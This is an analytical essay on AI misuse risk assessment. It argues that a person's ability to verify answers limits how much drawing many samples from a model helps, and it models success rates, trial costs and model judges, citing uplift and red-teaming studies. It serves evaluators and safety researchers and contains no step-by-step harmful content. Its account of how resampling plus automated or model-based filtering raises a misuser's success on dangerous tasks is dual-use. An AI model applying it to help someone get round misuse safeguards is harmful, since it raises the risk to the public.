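# Human verification ability as the limit on uplift from many AI samples

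## The claim that a misuser must recognise the right answer

Language models choose their words partly by chance, so a user who asks a model the same question twice will usually get two different answers. Suppose a model answers a hard technical question correctly once in twenty tries. A user who asks once has a 5% chance of getting a right answer. A user who asks a hundred times can expect about five right answers and has a more than 99% chance of getting at least one. But about ninety-five of the answers will be wrong, many of them may read just as well as the right ones, and none are labelled right or wrong. If the user picks one at random, the chance that it is right is again 5%.

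Researchers who assess how much an AI model would help someone do harm have to account for repeated attempts. A model that usually fails at a dangerous task may still succeed occasionally, and trying again takes little effort. One reply is that a person who needs the model's help won't recognise a right answer, so the extra attempts do them little good. It is hard to dispute that extra attempts add little if the person can't pick out the right answer, but the claim that they can't is a guess, which may be true of some tasks and false of others.

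### Samples, coverage and selection

A *sample* is one output that a model gives to a request. *Repeated sampling*, or resampling, means making the same request many times and keeping some of the outputs. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) ties the value of the technique to two quantities. The first, *coverage*, is the probability that at least one of k samples is right, whether or not anyone notices. Across a set of problems, it is the share with at least one right sample, which programming benchmarks call pass@k. The second, which the paper calls *precision*, is how often one can then find the right samples among them.

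The paper's title alludes to the idea that monkeys typing at random for ever would eventually produce any given text. Coverage behaves similarly, because a model that gives every possible text some chance, however small, reaches full coverage if the number of samples has no limit. That coverage is only useful to someone who can recognise the right text among the samples.

The one-in-twenty example works only if the rate applies to this particular question on every new try. A model that always answers one question in twenty correctly and always fails the other nineteen also scores 5% on average, but taking a hundred samples doesn't increase its coverage.

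*Selection* is choosing which of several samples to act on. Selecting well depends on *verification ability*, which is how well a person can tell right outputs from wrong ones before acting on them. This ability is described by the *hit rate*, h, which is the share of right outputs the person accepts, and the *false-acceptance rate*, f, which is the share of wrong outputs the person accepts. The hit rate alone is not enough, because someone who accepts every output has a perfect hit rate without telling right outputs from wrong ones. Selecting well requires a hit rate well above the false-acceptance rate.

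*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as coverage minus the success rate of a given method of choosing among the samples. Coverage is the highest success rate any method can reach, and a method reaches it only if it picks a correct sample every time there is one.

### Uplift

*Uplift* is how much better a person does with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have, usually the internet. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls this harmful capability uplift when the task is harmful, and measures it as the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference. If people can't do the task at all without the model, the ratio has no finite value, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign that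 the model has made a new kind of actor dangerous. Anthropic, which develops Claude, justifies the comparison in much the same way, saying that testers should measure a model's usefulness against the alternative people can reach most easily, which here is the internet.

An *uplift study* is an experiment comparing people with and without access to a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, describes the usual design, in which one group has AI tools and a control group has only basic internet access.

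The meaning of "uplift" is less settled than these definitions suggest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how several organisations use the word. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) applied the word to bad actors and real-world harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for changes in performance from one model version to the next, which leaves out the person who has to choose among the model's answers.

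### Two strengths of the claim

The article *Bio hazards* attributes the plainest version of the claim to Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has recorded oral histories of Cold War bioweapons programmes. She says that a user who needs a model's help will not know when its advice is bad. Her remark is about advice in general, but it can be applied to repeated sampling in a strong or a weak form. The strong form is that extra samples add nothing if the user cannot recognise the right output. The weak form is that the user's ability to recognise it limits how much extra samples add.

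In the strong form of the argument, a person turns to the model because he can't do the task, and so he can't tell a right output from a wrong one. He therefore picks blindly, and a blind pick from a hundred samples is right exactly as often as a single sample. The claim about blind picks is sound; it is the case in which h equals f. It is much less certain that someone who can't do a task can't recognise a right answer, and the argument also depends on no other person or tool choosing for him.

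Recognising a right answer is often easier than producing one. Someone who could never pick a lock can see that the door is open. For other tasks, checking is about as hard as doing. A long plan with one bad step looks sound until somebody carries it out, and a reader who could spot the step could perhaps have written the plan. So whether someone who can't do a task can still judge answers to it depends on the task and the person, and only experiments can settle it in a given case.

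Extra samples can also help a user who never picks the right answer. If twenty answers contradict one another, he learns not to trust the model on this question and may look elsewhere. Reading them may also teach him enough to become a better judge. But the strong form of the claim understates the limit in one respect, because choosing among samples can leave a poor judge worse off. If he is swayed by fluent writing and accepts a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, he would do better to take the first answer.

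The weak form of the claim holds even if the user has some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the earlier example, five of the hundred samples are right. A user who accepts four in five of the right answers and one in five of the wrong ones gets a shortlist of four right and nineteen wrong, so a pick from it is right about 17% of the time, more than three times as often as a blind pick. But a thousand samples would give him forty right and 190 wrong, which is the same proportion, so his chance stays at 17% however many samples he draws. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes the same cap in a comparison of two models. If a strong model's single try is right more often than the weak model's outputs that pass the check, no number of samples from the weak model will match it.

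The weak form is nearly a theorem, but it doesn't establish how high the cap is for real people on real tasks. If the same user accepted only 1% of wrong answers, his shortlist would hold four right answers and about one wrong one. His chance of choosing a right answer would then be around 80%, which is too high a cap to offer much reassurance about misuse.

### Why the number of tries matters to risk assessment

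AI developers use test results to judge whether a model would give dangerous help to people who would misuse it. In the commitments that Vaccaro and colleagues collect, OpenAI undertook to track whether its models give novices meaningful assistance beyond what they already had, and Anthropic whether its models significantly help individuals to deploy weapons of mass destruction. These commitments concern how much models help people, but the scores used to judge this often come from the model alone, in which case the tester has to decide how many tries to allow.

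Irregular, a firm that runs security tests on new models, argues against measuring only how often single attempts succeed. Its paper *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If 1% of runs succeed and each run costs a dollar, a success costs $100 on average, which plenty of attackers can afford, so the 1% success rate understates the risk.

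This calculation assumes that the attacker knows when a run has succeeded. Irregular's tests need no separate check, because the task has a definite objective and a run ends when the model reaches it. If each output instead needed a $1,000 trial to show whether it works, the model would still cost a dollar a try, but a success would cost about $100,000, nearly all of it for testing.

A many-attempt score errs in the other direction. To compute coverage, the tester marks every sample against an answer key, which the misuser doesn't have, and counts the question as solved if any sample is right. A score at a hundred attempts therefore describes a user who draws a hundred samples and always recognises a right answer if there is one. A score at one attempt describes a user who acts on the first sample, or one who picks blindly from a hundred, which has the same chance of success. Most people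 would presumably fall between the two, which in the one-in-twenty example means a chance of success anywhere from 5% to 99%.

A cautious tester might still report coverage, the higher figure, because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar argument about the statistics of uplift studies. But even poor models can approach maximum coverage when the tester allows enough samples, and a figure that is high for almost every model no longer separates the dangerous ones from the harmless ones.

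Vaccaro and colleagues point out that red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, end as soon as that output appears, so they don't show whether a user could have put it to use. If it took a hundred tries and a specialist to notice the one good answer, the exercise has shown coverage and perhaps little more.

A score therefore has a clear meaning only once the tester has said whose chances it describes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues more generally that each kind of evaluation builds in assumptions about the person who would misuse the model, and that those assumptions limit what its results can show. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the same model creates very different risks in the hands of a novice, a trained expert, a well-equipped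 organisation and a state programme, because some of them already have much of what they need. CSIS is referring to materials and equipment, among other things, and the ability to judge the model's answers belongs on that list too.

Here, a *novice* is a person without training in the specific field of the task, and an *expert* is a person with that training. An expert in one field may be a novice in another. For example, a good chemist may be no better than any other novice at judging a hundred samples of computer code.

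Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, proposed an order in which different users might benefit as models improve (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). At the first stage, a model doesn't help even an expert who already knows the answer and steers the conversation towards it. At the next it helps only that expert, later it helps experts who don't know the answer, and at the last stage it helps unskilled users. Esvelt expects gradients more than clean steps, and thinks a new model could skip a stage. He writes about steering a conversation, not choosing among samples, but someone who knows roughly what a right answer looks like can use that knowledge for both, by pressing the model when it goes wrong and by throwing out bad samples. A tester who has that knowledge will tend to overrate how much the model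 would help someone who lacks it.

### Who or what does the choosing

Before acting on any of a model's samples, a user can filter them in four ways: with their own judgement, a program, a real-world trial or another model. Experiments with repeated sampling differ in which of these were available, and results from people who could use only their own judgement are weak evidence about people who could run a test.

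The claim is about the user's ability to judge answers, which doesn't depend only on his training. With internet access, he can look up parts of an answer, compare it with a textbook, and reject samples that get the checkable parts wrong. He will still miss errors in the parts he can't look up.

A program can choose among the samples where an *automatic check* exists, meaning a test that a machine runs to mark an output right or wrong without human judgement. Examples are unit tests, which run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one, and proof checkers for formal mathematics. Brown and colleagues divide their tasks by whether such tools exist, as they do for code and formal proofs but mostly don't for ordinary maths word problems. With a good check, the strong form of the claim is false, because a person who can't read code can still run the tests and keep whatever passes.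 Somebody must have written the tests, though, and careless tests let wrong outputs through, as a careless reader would.

A *real-world trial* means acting on an output to see whether it works, which can take time or money or risk detection. The user doesn't need to understand why the output works, so in principle anyone can run one. The consequences of failure vary enormously. Irregular contrasts attackers who spread their attempts over many targets, for whom a failed try may change nothing, with an attacker who is after one well-guarded system, where a failure can alert the defenders and permanently close off the route. When a long procedure fails, the failure also often doesn't reveal which step was at fault, so a user may carry out a correct sample badly and then discard it.

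A *model judge* is a language model that scores or compares outputs. A novice can use one as easily as an expert can, and the quality of the judgement then depends on the model rather than on him. If the same model generates and judges the answers, it may well make the same mistakes in both roles. A simple vote among the samples also depends on the model. Five correct answers in a hundred can win if the other ninety-five are all different, but if one mistake appears more often than the right answer, the vote will pick the mistake. When Brown and colleagues drew more samples on maths problems, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) grew more than the accuracy of either voting or model scoring.

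Users can also combine these filters. A user with a hundred candidate answers might have a model discard ninety, then read the remaining ten and try two. Those two trials could easily take more resources than all the earlier steps.

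## How the gain from extra samples depends on who chooses

What a user gets from many samples depends mostly on the chance p that any one sample is right, and on the user's hit rate h and false-acceptance rate f. The number of samples, k, matters only up to a point, which comes earlier for a poor judge than for a good one.

### From coverage to an accepted answer

Suppose that each sample is right with probability p, and that one sample's being right has no bearing on the next. One sample is wrong with probability 1 − p, and all k samples are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. Coverage is what remains:

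coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.05, coverage passes 50% at fourteen samples and reaches 99.4% at a hundred. Testers don't know p, so they estimate coverage from a batch of samples. Brown and colleagues drew a large batch for each problem, counted the correct samples, and calculated how often k samples from that batch would include at least one correct one.

Now let a user read the samples one at a time and act on the first he accepts. With probability ph, the next sample is right and he accepts it. With probability (1 − p)f, it is wrong and he accepts it anyway. Otherwise he rejects it and reads on. The rejected samples have no effect on what he does, so the chance that the sample he acts on is right is

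ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

A sample with p = 0.05 has odds of 1 to 19 of being right before anyone judges it, and acceptance multiplies those odds by h/f. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived this formula in *ROC-n-reroll* for programs that score a model's answers, but the derivation doesn't require the judge to be a program. The result is the same whether the user acts on the first sample he accepts or reads them all and picks at random from those he accepted.

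The formula doesn't contain k, the number of samples. The number matters only because a user with few samples may reject them all. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact correction: multiply by 1 − (1 − s)^k, the chance that the user accepts at least one of k samples, where s = ph + (1 − p)f is the chance that he accepts any given sample.

An expert might have h = 0.8 and f = 0.02, and a novice h = 0.6 and f = 0.4. These rates are illustrative and don't come from any experiment. With p = 0.05, their chances of acting on a right answer are as follows.

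| Samples available | Coverage | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 30.9% | 7.3% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 67.6% | 7.3% |
| 1,000 | about 100% | 67.8% | 7.3% |

Extra samples help people who have good reasons for rejecting most of them. With one sample, an expert and a novice have similar success rates. With a hundred, the expert succeeds about 68% of the time and the novice about 7%, only slightly better than picking blindly. The expert reads about 17 samples before acting, while the novice accepts so readily that he reads an average of 2.4, and the rest don't affect his result.

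Because most samples are wrong, small changes in the false-acceptance rate f have large effects. If the expert's f rises from 2% to 4%, his result falls from 68% to 51%. His hit rate would have to fall from 80% to 40% to lower his result as much.

### Trials as a substitute for judgement

So far the user has acted only once. He may instead be able to act on an accepted sample, see it fail, and go back for another. If each sample he accepts has probability q of being right, and a trial always shows whether it was, then at least one of n trials succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n, which is the coverage formula with q in place of p.

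The novice's q is about 7%, and ten trials raise his chance of success to about 53%. Trying ten samples without reading any gives about 40%, so his judgement adds about 13 percentage points. With fifteen trials he matches what the expert achieves with one, while a user who reads nothing needs about 22. If trials took no time or effort, a user could try every sample, and his success rate would equal coverage however bad his judgement was. An accurate automatic check amounts to such a trial, so a user who has one needs to know almost nothing himself.

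Using extra trials in place of expert judgment gets expensive when each trial is expensive. On average, the expert needs about 1.5 trials per success, the novice about 14, and the user who reads nothing 20. At $10 a trial, an expert's opinion is hardly worth paying for. At $10,000 a trial, a success costs the expert about $15,000 and the novice about $137,000, nearly all of it spent on wrong answers. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery by AI systems, also describes this shift, in which checking becomes the bottleneck once it takes far more resources to check a candidate than to generate one.

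Besides using up money, failed trials can carry a risk of discovery, which is harder to offset. Suppose each failed trial carries a 20% chance that someone notices and ends the whole attempt. The novice's chance of success in ten trials then falls from 53% to about 27%, and even unlimited trials would give him only 28%. The expert, who seldom needs a third trial, still has about a 91% chance. A failed trial is also less informative for a clumsy user, because he may have botched a right answer. If the novice botches half of the right answers he tries, ten trials with no risk of discovery give him a 31% chance of success.

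If a failure also does harm, the odds that an accepted answer is right determine the greatest loss a user can sensibly risk. The expert's odds are about 2 to 1, so acting is worthwhile for him as long as the harm from a failure is less than about twice the benefit of a success. For the novice, the harm has to be less than about a thirteenth of that. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* included penalties for mistakes in an experiment with model-written programs that had to pass a set of tests. When the penalty for a wrong program that passed was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even though sampling carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty for mistakes, the best number of attempts was zero.

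### Who gains most

Uplift also depends on how often each user would succeed without the model, which the 68% and the 7% don't take into account. A third kind of user falls between the expert and the novice. He couldn't work out the answer himself but has seen enough sound work in or near the field to tell good from bad fairly well. If this middle user has h = 0.7 and f = 0.07, he succeeds about 35% of the time, after reading about ten samples. We also assume that without the model the expert succeeds 50% of the time, the middle user 5% and the novice 1%.

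| User | h/f | Unaided | With 100 samples | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 40 | 50% | 68% | 18 | 1.4 |
| Middle user | 10 | 5% | 35% | 30 | 6.9 |
| Novice | 1.5 | 1% | 7% | 6 | 7.3 |

The expert gains modestly from extra samples because he could already do half of the work, and the novice gains little because he can't tell which of his samples are right. People who can recognise an answer they couldn't produce gain the most. If that is right, a study that recruits only complete novices and leading experts will miss the group with the largest gain.

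The ranking depends on the measure, though. Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as a ratio, which puts the novice slightly ahead. A baseline of 2% instead of 1% would halve the novice's ratio, but preferring percentage points to ratios is still a choice. The number of users at each level also matters. If there are five novices for every middle user, the novices' small gains add up to more extra successes.

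The gain also depends on how often the model is right. If p were 0.5 instead of 0.05, the gains would be about 48 points for the expert, 86 for the middle user and 59 for the novice. Above roughly p = 0.93, the novice gains most, because almost any answer he accepts is right. So the middle user gains more than the others when the model is often wrong, which is also when people bother to resample.

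Cheap trials narrow the gap between the novice and the middle user. Here the comparison has to be fair, because people without the model can make ten attempts too. If their attempts are independent, the expert succeeds almost every time unaided and gains nothing from the model. The middle user goes from 40% to about 97% and the novice from 10% to 53%, which are gains of 57 and 44 points. (Independence probably flatters the unaided, who may well repeat their own mistakes.)

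No experiment has tested this ranking directly. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, from an experiment that randomly assigned participants to study a technical subject with either a language model or traditional resources. The model helped on average, but the gains were very uneven, and neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted them. Skill at eliciting, filtering and verifying the model's answers did, and participants with little of this skill gained little or did worse. This fits the idea that the ability to judge answers is separable from knowledge of the subject, and that the gain depends on the ability to judge. But the measure combines verification with skill at eliciting answers, and the participants were learning a subject, not picking one answer out of a hundred.

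*Verified, not generated* (2026) sorts earlier studies by whether AI narrowed or widened the gap between weak and strong users. AI narrowed the gap where it had expertise that weaker users lacked or produced reliably good output, which corresponds to a high p. In the studies where AI widened the gap or did harm, users had to decide what to accept, as did the entrepreneurs in *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), where the weaker ones lost revenue and profit. *Verified, not generated* sorted the studies after their results were known, and the studies differ in many other ways, so the pattern supports the arithmetic only loosely.

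### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation uses one p for the task, but p varies a great deal between tasks, and an average hides this. On a set of 128 maths problems, Iyengar reports that one model was right 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten samples would have given 96% coverage. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Sometimes p is effectively zero. Brown and colleagues took 10,000 samples per problem from each of the Pythia models, a family of small open models, on a set of competitive programming problems, and not one sample was right.

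A judge doesn't know when he faces such a task, and if f is above zero he will eventually accept an answer. The novice does so after two or three samples and the expert after about fifty. An answer accepted after a long run of rejections is therefore less likely to be right. Suppose half of the expert's tasks have p = 0.05 and half have p = 0. If he accepts the first sample, it is right about 51% of the time. If he rejects fifty in a row and then accepts one, it is right only about 19% of the time, because by then the task is probably one the model can't do. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern when human experts rechecked maths answers that had passed an imperfect check. The more samples a problem had needed before one passed, the more often the pass was false. More samples can thus make a user's accepted answers worse on average across tasks, even though they can't on any single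 task with a fixed p and a fixed standard.

Samples also share errors, which can help or hurt the user. Suppose the ninety-five wrong samples all give the same wrong answer, the five right ones all give the same right answer, and the user judges each answer once and sticks to his verdict. He then has only two candidates to judge. The novice has one wrong answer to reject instead of ninety-five, and his result rises from 7% to about 37%. With two trials, he could try both answers. But if he finds the shared mistake convincing, more samples won't help him, and the same is true of an expert. Iyengar's formula doesn't account for near-duplicate samples, and Iyengar warns that it may be wrong for that reason when there are many samples. Anyone who measures f per sample should probably count distinct answers too.

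For k to drop out, the user's standard for accepting an answer must also stay fixed. A user with a hundred samples can be pickier than a user with five. If the novice became so strict that he accepted only 6% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, h/f would rise from 1.5 to 6 and an accepted answer would be right 24% of the time. He would have to read eighty samples on average to find one he accepted. With only a hundred available he would often find none, which would bring his overall chance of getting a right answer down to 17%, still more than twice what it was under his original standard.

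Strictness only helps if the answers a judge likes best are the ones most often right. Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge's results with few samples can't settle this, because they are compatible with almost any result with many samples, from complete failure to perfection. Even if a judge's results never get worse as he becomes stricter, his early results don't show whether he has reached his ceiling or will eventually be right every time. Dorner and colleagues also showed that picking the favourite from a large number of samples leads to the same ceiling as raising the standard and taking the first sample that meets it, so a user can't avoid the limit by ranking samples instead.

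Reading many samples might make the user a better judge. If forty samples taught the novice enough to judge like the middle user, his chance of success would rise from 7% to 35%, far more than any number of extra samples could raise it without learning. It is unclear how often this happens. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) surveyed university students, who strongly endorsed checking a model's output but reported less growth in their ability to evaluate its accuracy. One student first accepted a wrong answer on an unfamiliar point of tax law and concluded that judging such answers takes knowledge of the field. These self-reports are weak evidence. Still, the novice would probably learn slowly from reading alone, because nobody tells him whether his verdicts are right, whereas he would at least learn that he was wrong if he tried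 an answer and it failed.

Fluent wrong answers have the opposite effect. The rate f depends on the model as well as the judge, because a model that makes more plausible mistakes raises f even if the judge stays the same. Suppose a new model is right twice as often as the old one, with p = 0.1, but its mistakes fool the expert twice as often, with f = 0.04. His final accuracy is 69%, almost the same as before. Iyengar finds a similar effect with fixed tests, which wrong programs from stronger models pass more often than those from weaker ones. A value of f measured with last year's model may therefore be too low for this year's.

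The formula also treats an answer as wholly right or wholly wrong, but a user can take different steps from different samples. Suppose a task has five steps, each right 55% of the time independently of the others, so a whole answer is right 5% of the time. If users can judge single steps as well as they judged whole answers, and the steps fit together, the expert's success rate rises from 68% to 90% and the middle user's from 35% to 67%. The novice's rises only from 7% to 11%, because he has five chances to pick a bad step. Combining samples widens the gap between the expert and the novice, and the middle user again gains most.

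A user can also have the model combine samples by showing it earlier ones and asking for a better answer. Brown and colleagues suggest this as a refinement of repeated sampling, particularly where a tool can identify which earlier attempts failed. Without such a tool, the user has to decide what to feed back. According to *NOVA*, when wrong candidates pass an imperfect check and shape later generations, the same error can keep coming back, reinforced each time. This is a real danger for a novice who accepts two in five wrong answers, because his later samples would no longer be fresh attempts and would increasingly repeat errors he had failed to reject.

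## Maths and programming problems: automatic checks, votes and model judges

The examples so far used invented values of h and f. Researchers can take real measurements on maths and programming problems, because they have the answers and can compare how often the samples include a correct one with how often a given method picks it. The main objection to the claim that a user must recognise the right answer himself is that a model might do it for him, and this objection also comes from these experiments.

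### Ten thousand samples per problem

In 2024, Brown and colleagues tested repeated sampling on five sets of problems. GSM8K has grade-school maths word problems, and MATH has harder ones. MiniF2F-MATH restates maths problems in a formal language so that the Lean proof checker can accept or reject each proof. CodeContests has competitive programming problems with test cases. SWE-bench Lite has real issues from software projects, and each project's own unit tests check the model's changes. On the first four sets, the researchers drew 10,000 samples per problem from two sizes of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. On SWE-bench Lite, where one sample is a whole session of reading and editing code, they drew 250 per problem from another open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct.

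Coverage rose on all five sets. GPT-4o beat these three weaker models on every task when each model had one sample, but with enough samples, each of the three covered more problems than GPT-4o solved in one try. Further tests on MATH and CodeContests included much smaller models, and some of the steepest gains came from models that almost never succeeded on the first try.

| Model | Problems | Coverage, one sample | Coverage, many samples |
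|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |

For the Llama and Gemma models, each tenfold increase in samples added roughly the same number of percentage points to coverage over much of the range. Most of the curves fit the formula coverage ≈ exp(ak^b), where k is the number of samples and a and b are constants that differ by model and task.

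On the three sets with an automatic check, coverage was also the success rate. DeepSeek's 56% was above the best single-attempt result at the time, 43%. Five DeepSeek samples per issue solved 29.6% of the issues for about $11 in total, while one sample per issue from Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

The checks also had faults. In 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the same repair could pass on one run and fail on the next. In 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests failed solutions that the dataset lists as correct. Rejecting correct programs mostly means more samples are needed, which does less damage than accepting wrong ones.

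The word problems had no automatic check, so Brown and colleagues compared three ways of choosing an answer. A *majority vote* takes the most common final answer. A *reward model*, which is trained to score outputs, can pick the sample with the highest score. The third method is a vote that weights each sample by its score. All three stopped improving at around 100 samples. For the smaller Llama model on MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from answering 40.5% of problems correctly to 41.4%.

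The researchers read the reasoning in 105 right samples from GSM8K to check whether they were lucky guesses with nonsensical steps, which no judge could have told from the wrong samples. More than 90% of the reasoning was sound, including most of it on problems that the model rarely solved, so a better judge could have used it to help identify right samples. The researchers also found a mistake in the answer key, on the only GSM8K problem for which the larger Llama model never gave the "right" answer in 10,000 attempts.

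### Why votes level off

A user can take a majority vote without knowing the subject, because it only requires counting answers. But the most common answer wins even when it is wrong, so voting can do worse than a single sample. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote among thousands of samples is almost never right. If the two percentages were swapped, the vote would almost always be right. As more samples are added, accuracy across a set of both kinds of problem levels off at the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right.

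Voting therefore helps most with questions the model already gets right fairly often. The extra coverage from going from 100 to 10,000 samples comes from correct answers that turn up perhaps once in several hundred tries, and these lose the vote unless the wrong answers are extremely scattered. The same kind of rare success matters in misuse assessments that allow many attempts.

Voting also requires answers that match. A program can count how many samples end in 42, but two ten-page proofs or long plans will almost never be identical, so somebody has to judge whether they amount to the same thing before the votes can be counted.

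### A model in place of the human judge

On some tasks, a user can have a model judge choose among the samples, and the user's own ability to verify answers then limits uplift much less. These are tasks where the model finds it easier to check an answer than to produce one, and where the judge makes different mistakes from the generator.

Weaver, the method introduced in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, is good evidence for the objection. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, answered each question 100 times, and 33 other open models scored the answers. Some of these judges were reward models, and others were ordinary language models prompted to judge. The success rates of single judges differed by up to 37.5 percentage points, so a plain average gives the bad judges too much weight. Weaver instead weights each judge by its estimated accuracy.

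Weaver estimates each judge's accuracy without the large answer key this normally requires. It turns every score into a yes or a no, drops the least informative judges, and counts how often each pair of judges agrees. If the judges make mistakes independently, they agree mainly because each tends to be right, so Weaver can calculate each judge's accuracy from how often the pairs agree. It still needs answers to about 1% of the questions, typically five to ten, to estimate what share of the samples is correct.

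| Method | MATH-500 (maths) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote of 100 | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Weaver on 100 | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Coverage at 100 | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

On average, Weaver captured about 82% of the possible gain over the first sample, while majority voting captured about 16%. The judges had at most 72 billion parameters, yet the result slightly exceeded that of o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers then trained a far smaller model to imitate Weaver's scores, and it kept about 98% of the accuracy with a tiny fraction of the computing. A user could have run all of this without knowing any graduate science.

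But the generator was already right on 68% of first tries, so this was far from the one-in-twenty case. AIMO 2024 is a much harder set of maths problems with few right samples, and Weaver had trouble finding those. The science result may also be fragile. Iyengar took the Weaver team's published scores for a larger set of GPQA questions, with samples from an older Llama model, and submitted the top-scoring answer each time. This was right about 43% of the time, worse than relying on a single judge's verdict (46–49%). The same scores did very well on MATH-500, at 86–93%.

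### When judges share mistakes

Weaver's estimates assume that judges err independently. Iyengar examined eight of its model judges on MATH-500 and found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. That makes h/f about 1.8, not much better than the invented novice's 1.5. If the ratio were the same on a task where one answer in twenty is right, about 9% of the answers such a judge accepted would be right.

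Asking more judges doesn't necessarily help. If most judges accept a wrong answer, a majority vote among them makes a probable mistake nearly certain. On MATH-500, going from one verdict to the majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more, and Iyengar calculated that the extra verdicts lowered the ceiling on success for 61% of the problems. Overall success changed by no more than 0.3 points, so the extra verdicts did little harm but brought no benefit. On GPQA, where the judges shared fewer mistakes, nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success with 64 samples by 4.8 points.

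Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten model judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. Together, the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for correlated measurements, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), gives the same figure for n = 10 and r = 0.21. As n grows, the result approaches 1/r, so no number of such judges would be worth more than about five independent ones. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate frontier models, including models from different companies, so using better models may improve each judge without making the judges more independent.

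*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a model judge tends to mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same wrong answer. The judge therefore overrates models that are less accurate than itself and, in some cases, models from its own developer.

A model that judges its own samples shares the most mistakes with the generator. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* by having models repeatedly rank right and wrong samples. Averaging many comparisons corrects the mistake if a model prefers the wrong sample in 30% of them, but makes it permanent if the model does so in 80%. With 128 samples per problem from two small open models, their best method levelled off an average of 14.3 points below coverage. They estimated that these permanent mistakes would make up 91–99% of the remaining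 ranking error as computing grew.

The gap persists in stronger models. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among eight of its own attempts at command-line tasks, its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below coverage. Better selection could also help the leading models of autumn 2026. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks, coverage with five attempts exceeds single-attempt accuracy by 13 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and by 21 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

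Buvanesh and colleagues also observed the feedback problem that *NOVA* predicts, in which uncaught errors spread through later samples. They had a small model write new answers from its earlier ones over ten rounds. Starting with 128 samples instead of 8 used about sixteen times as much compute and lowered final accuracy by 6 points. On one programming problem, a type of invalid output grew from 5.8% of the first batch to 40% of the last. Accuracy rose with the number of samples when the model scored each batch and discarded the worse half, so even a biased judge can be a useful filter.

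A preliminary experiment by the same researchers suggests that using other models as judges reduces the bias. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a much larger effect. On AIME 2024, a maths competition, choosing the answer on which independently trained models agreed captured all of the possible gain, while a single model that scored its own samples gained almost nothing on any benchmark. The single model's poor result partly reflects a crude method, since it scored each sample alone. Buvanesh and colleagues got real gains from self-judging by having the model compare four samples side by side. Choosing by agreement among models, like ordinary voting, depends on having short final answers to compare.

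Limiting what a judge may do can also help. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), a judge free to overrule a majority vote gave roughly no improvement over the vote alone. When the same judge could overrule the vote only on specific evidence, it did best of all the methods tested. Nobody has yet replicated the experiment.

### Stronger generators and fixed checks

A fixed set of tests is more likely to accept a wrong program if a stronger model wrote it. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* first reported this effect, and Iyengar measured it on a larger scale. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Iyengar checked programs with the original tests and used a more thorough set to determine which were correct. The false-acceptance rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, ranking by accuracy gave almost the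 same order as ranking by false-acceptance rate (a correlation of 0.97). Presumably, strong models mostly make mistakes on unusual inputs that simple tests leave out.

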